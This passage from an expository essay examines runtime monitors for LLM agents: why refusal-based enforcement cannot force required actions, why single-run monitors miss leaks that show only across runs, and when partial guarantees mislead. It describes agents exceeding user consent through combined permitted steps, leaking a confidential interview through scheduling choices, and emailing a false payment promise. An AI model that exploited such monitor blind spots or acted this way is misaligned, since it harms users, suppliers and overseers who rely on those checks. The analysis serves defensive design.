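| Notify the customer within ten actions | At the tenth action, if it isn't the notice | Block any tenth action except the notice |

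The 24-hour rule is a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor can't stop time from passing. Software can check whether the agent met the deadline but can't make it do so. A monitor can enforce the ten-action rule because it controls the agent's actions. But an agent can stop after nine actions without breaking the rule or telling the customer about the refund.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports tests of a gate that refuses wrong bookings. The gate could prevent wrong actions but couldn't make the agent take the right one, and the remaining failures were omissions.

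Explaining a refusal well can make the agent more likely to take the right action. In the *ActPlane* experiment with 190 traces, one version of the system gave the agent only a generic error when it refused an action. This version detected about as many violations as the full system, but the agent went on to comply after only 31.4% of detections. When the message explained the rule and how to satisfy it, the agent complied after 97.7%. The explanation depends on the model's cooperation, so it doesn't carry the same guarantee as the refusal.

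A system can enforce more rules if it can do more than refuse actions. *Kairos* holds an action's effects and checks them before releasing them. The refund system could hold each payment until the agent has written the notice, then send both. But if the agent never wrote the notice, the customer wouldn't get the money. The company could instead schedule an ordinary program to send a standard notice after 20 hours if the agent hasn't sent one.

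### Secrets that show only across several runs

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free. The reasons for the busy slots are private and mustn't affect which times it offers. Suppose it receives two calendars that differ only in one reason:

| | Calendar A | Calendar B |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Wednesday and Thursday | Wednesday and Thursday |
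| Busy on Tuesday because of | A team meeting | A confidential interview |
| The assistant offers | Wednesday | Thursday |

Both offers are true, and neither message mentions the interview. But if the assistant regularly responds this way, someone who knows its habits can infer the interview from an offer of Thursday, because the offer differs between the runs.

For runs t and t′, let A be the information that the assistant may use and O what it discloses. The policy is:

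for all t and t′, if A(t) = A(t′), then O(t) = O(t′)

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement on a whole set of runs. The requirement here restricts how runs may differ from each other, so a single run always satisfies it. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, and so detects none of these leaks. Pandey and colleagues prove that this holds whatever method the monitor uses. When they asked nine language models to judge an example, the models approved nearly every action shown alone but flagged the problem when shown both runs together.

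Although refusing more actions can't violate a safety property, it can violate this policy by creating a leak. If the assistant chooses between Wednesday and Thursday at random, its offer reveals nothing about Tuesday. But if a monitor stops it from offering Wednesday when the calendar contains an interview, the recipient can infer from an offer of Wednesday that there is no interview, and from a long run of Thursdays that there probably is one.

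Engineers can approximate the policy with labels that a monitor checks in a single run, but labels that follow only copied data miss this leak, because the assistant copies nothing about the interview into its offer. If the labels cover anything the interview might have influenced, the assistant can't offer any times once it has read the calendar. *ActPlane*'s labels stay on by default, so in a long session they can build up and block more and more legitimate work.

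The best solution here is to change the calendar tool to return only which times are free. An agent that never receives the reasons can't base its offers on them. If the agent needs the private information, the team can run it many times before release on pairs of calendars like these and compare the offers. One pair of runs isn't enough, because the offered days may differ by chance.

### Permitted actions, words and fairness

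A monitor can catch some harm that results from a combination of permitted actions. In another of Pandey and colleagues' tests, an agent took steps that were each permitted but together went beyond the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared actions with the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that also tracked how the actions combined eliminated the violations. Such tracking works only for combinations that the policy's writers anticipated. The unrequested payments to a dinner companion in Yu and colleagues' banking tests broke no rule because nobody had anticipated them.

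An agent can also cause harm with words alone. Suppose the payments agent emails a supplier to say that its money will arrive on Friday, although the company has no plan to pay. The supplier might miss its own payroll. The recipient is correct and the message contains nothing confidential, so the email rule allows it. A rule could stop this email only if it could detect that the promise is false.

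The *ActPlane* study found many such requirements in the instruction files of 64 software projects. Of 1,361 policies, 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, and another 38% depended on what a file contained. A company can have a language model judge such cases and pass the result to the engine, but the model can make the same kind of errors as the file classifier.

"Be fair to suppliers" is harder still, because fairness often depends on a comparison. Paying a small supplier after 30 days may be fair if everyone waits 30 days and unfair if large suppliers wait ten. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, a limit on the average response time over all of a system's runs, which nobody can check from a single run.

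The company could adopt a precise substitute, such as a rule that small suppliers wait on average no more than two days longer than large ones. Software can calculate this from the ledger and raise an alarm, though by then some suppliers have already waited. The rule also leaves out much of what people mean by fairness, such as whether the agent accepts one supplier's account of a dispute more readily than another's. The company still needs someone to review those cases.

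### When a partial guarantee is worth having

People who favour enforcement can accept all of this and still prefer a rule to an instruction in a prompt, because the model may not follow the instruction. Even a rule that covers only payments to unlisted accounts provides a guarantee for those payments, which a prompt can't do for any action.

This argument is sound when four conditions hold:

- every route to the action goes through the enforcement point;
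- the facts come from accurate records that the agent can't alter;
- the violation shows within one run, before the harm occurs;
- the rule blocks little enough legitimate work that staff don't switch it off.

The payee rule can meet all four conditions. The email rule meets the second only as far as the file labels are accurate, so it reduces leaks without ruling them out. That can still be a large improvement on a prompt, but the company has to measure it. A rule about fairness usually fails the third condition, so the company has to rely mostly on the prompt, training and human review.

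A partial guarantee can also do harm if the company treats it as a complete one. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that protection mechanisms that seem impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system. Suppose agents try to send confidential material outside in 2% of 1,000 sessions, and the engine stops 95% of those attempts. The engine cuts the number of leaks from 20 to one. If the company then trusts the engine enough to give agents access to confidential files in 30,000 sessions, it will have 30 leaks at the same rates, more than the 20 it had without the engine.
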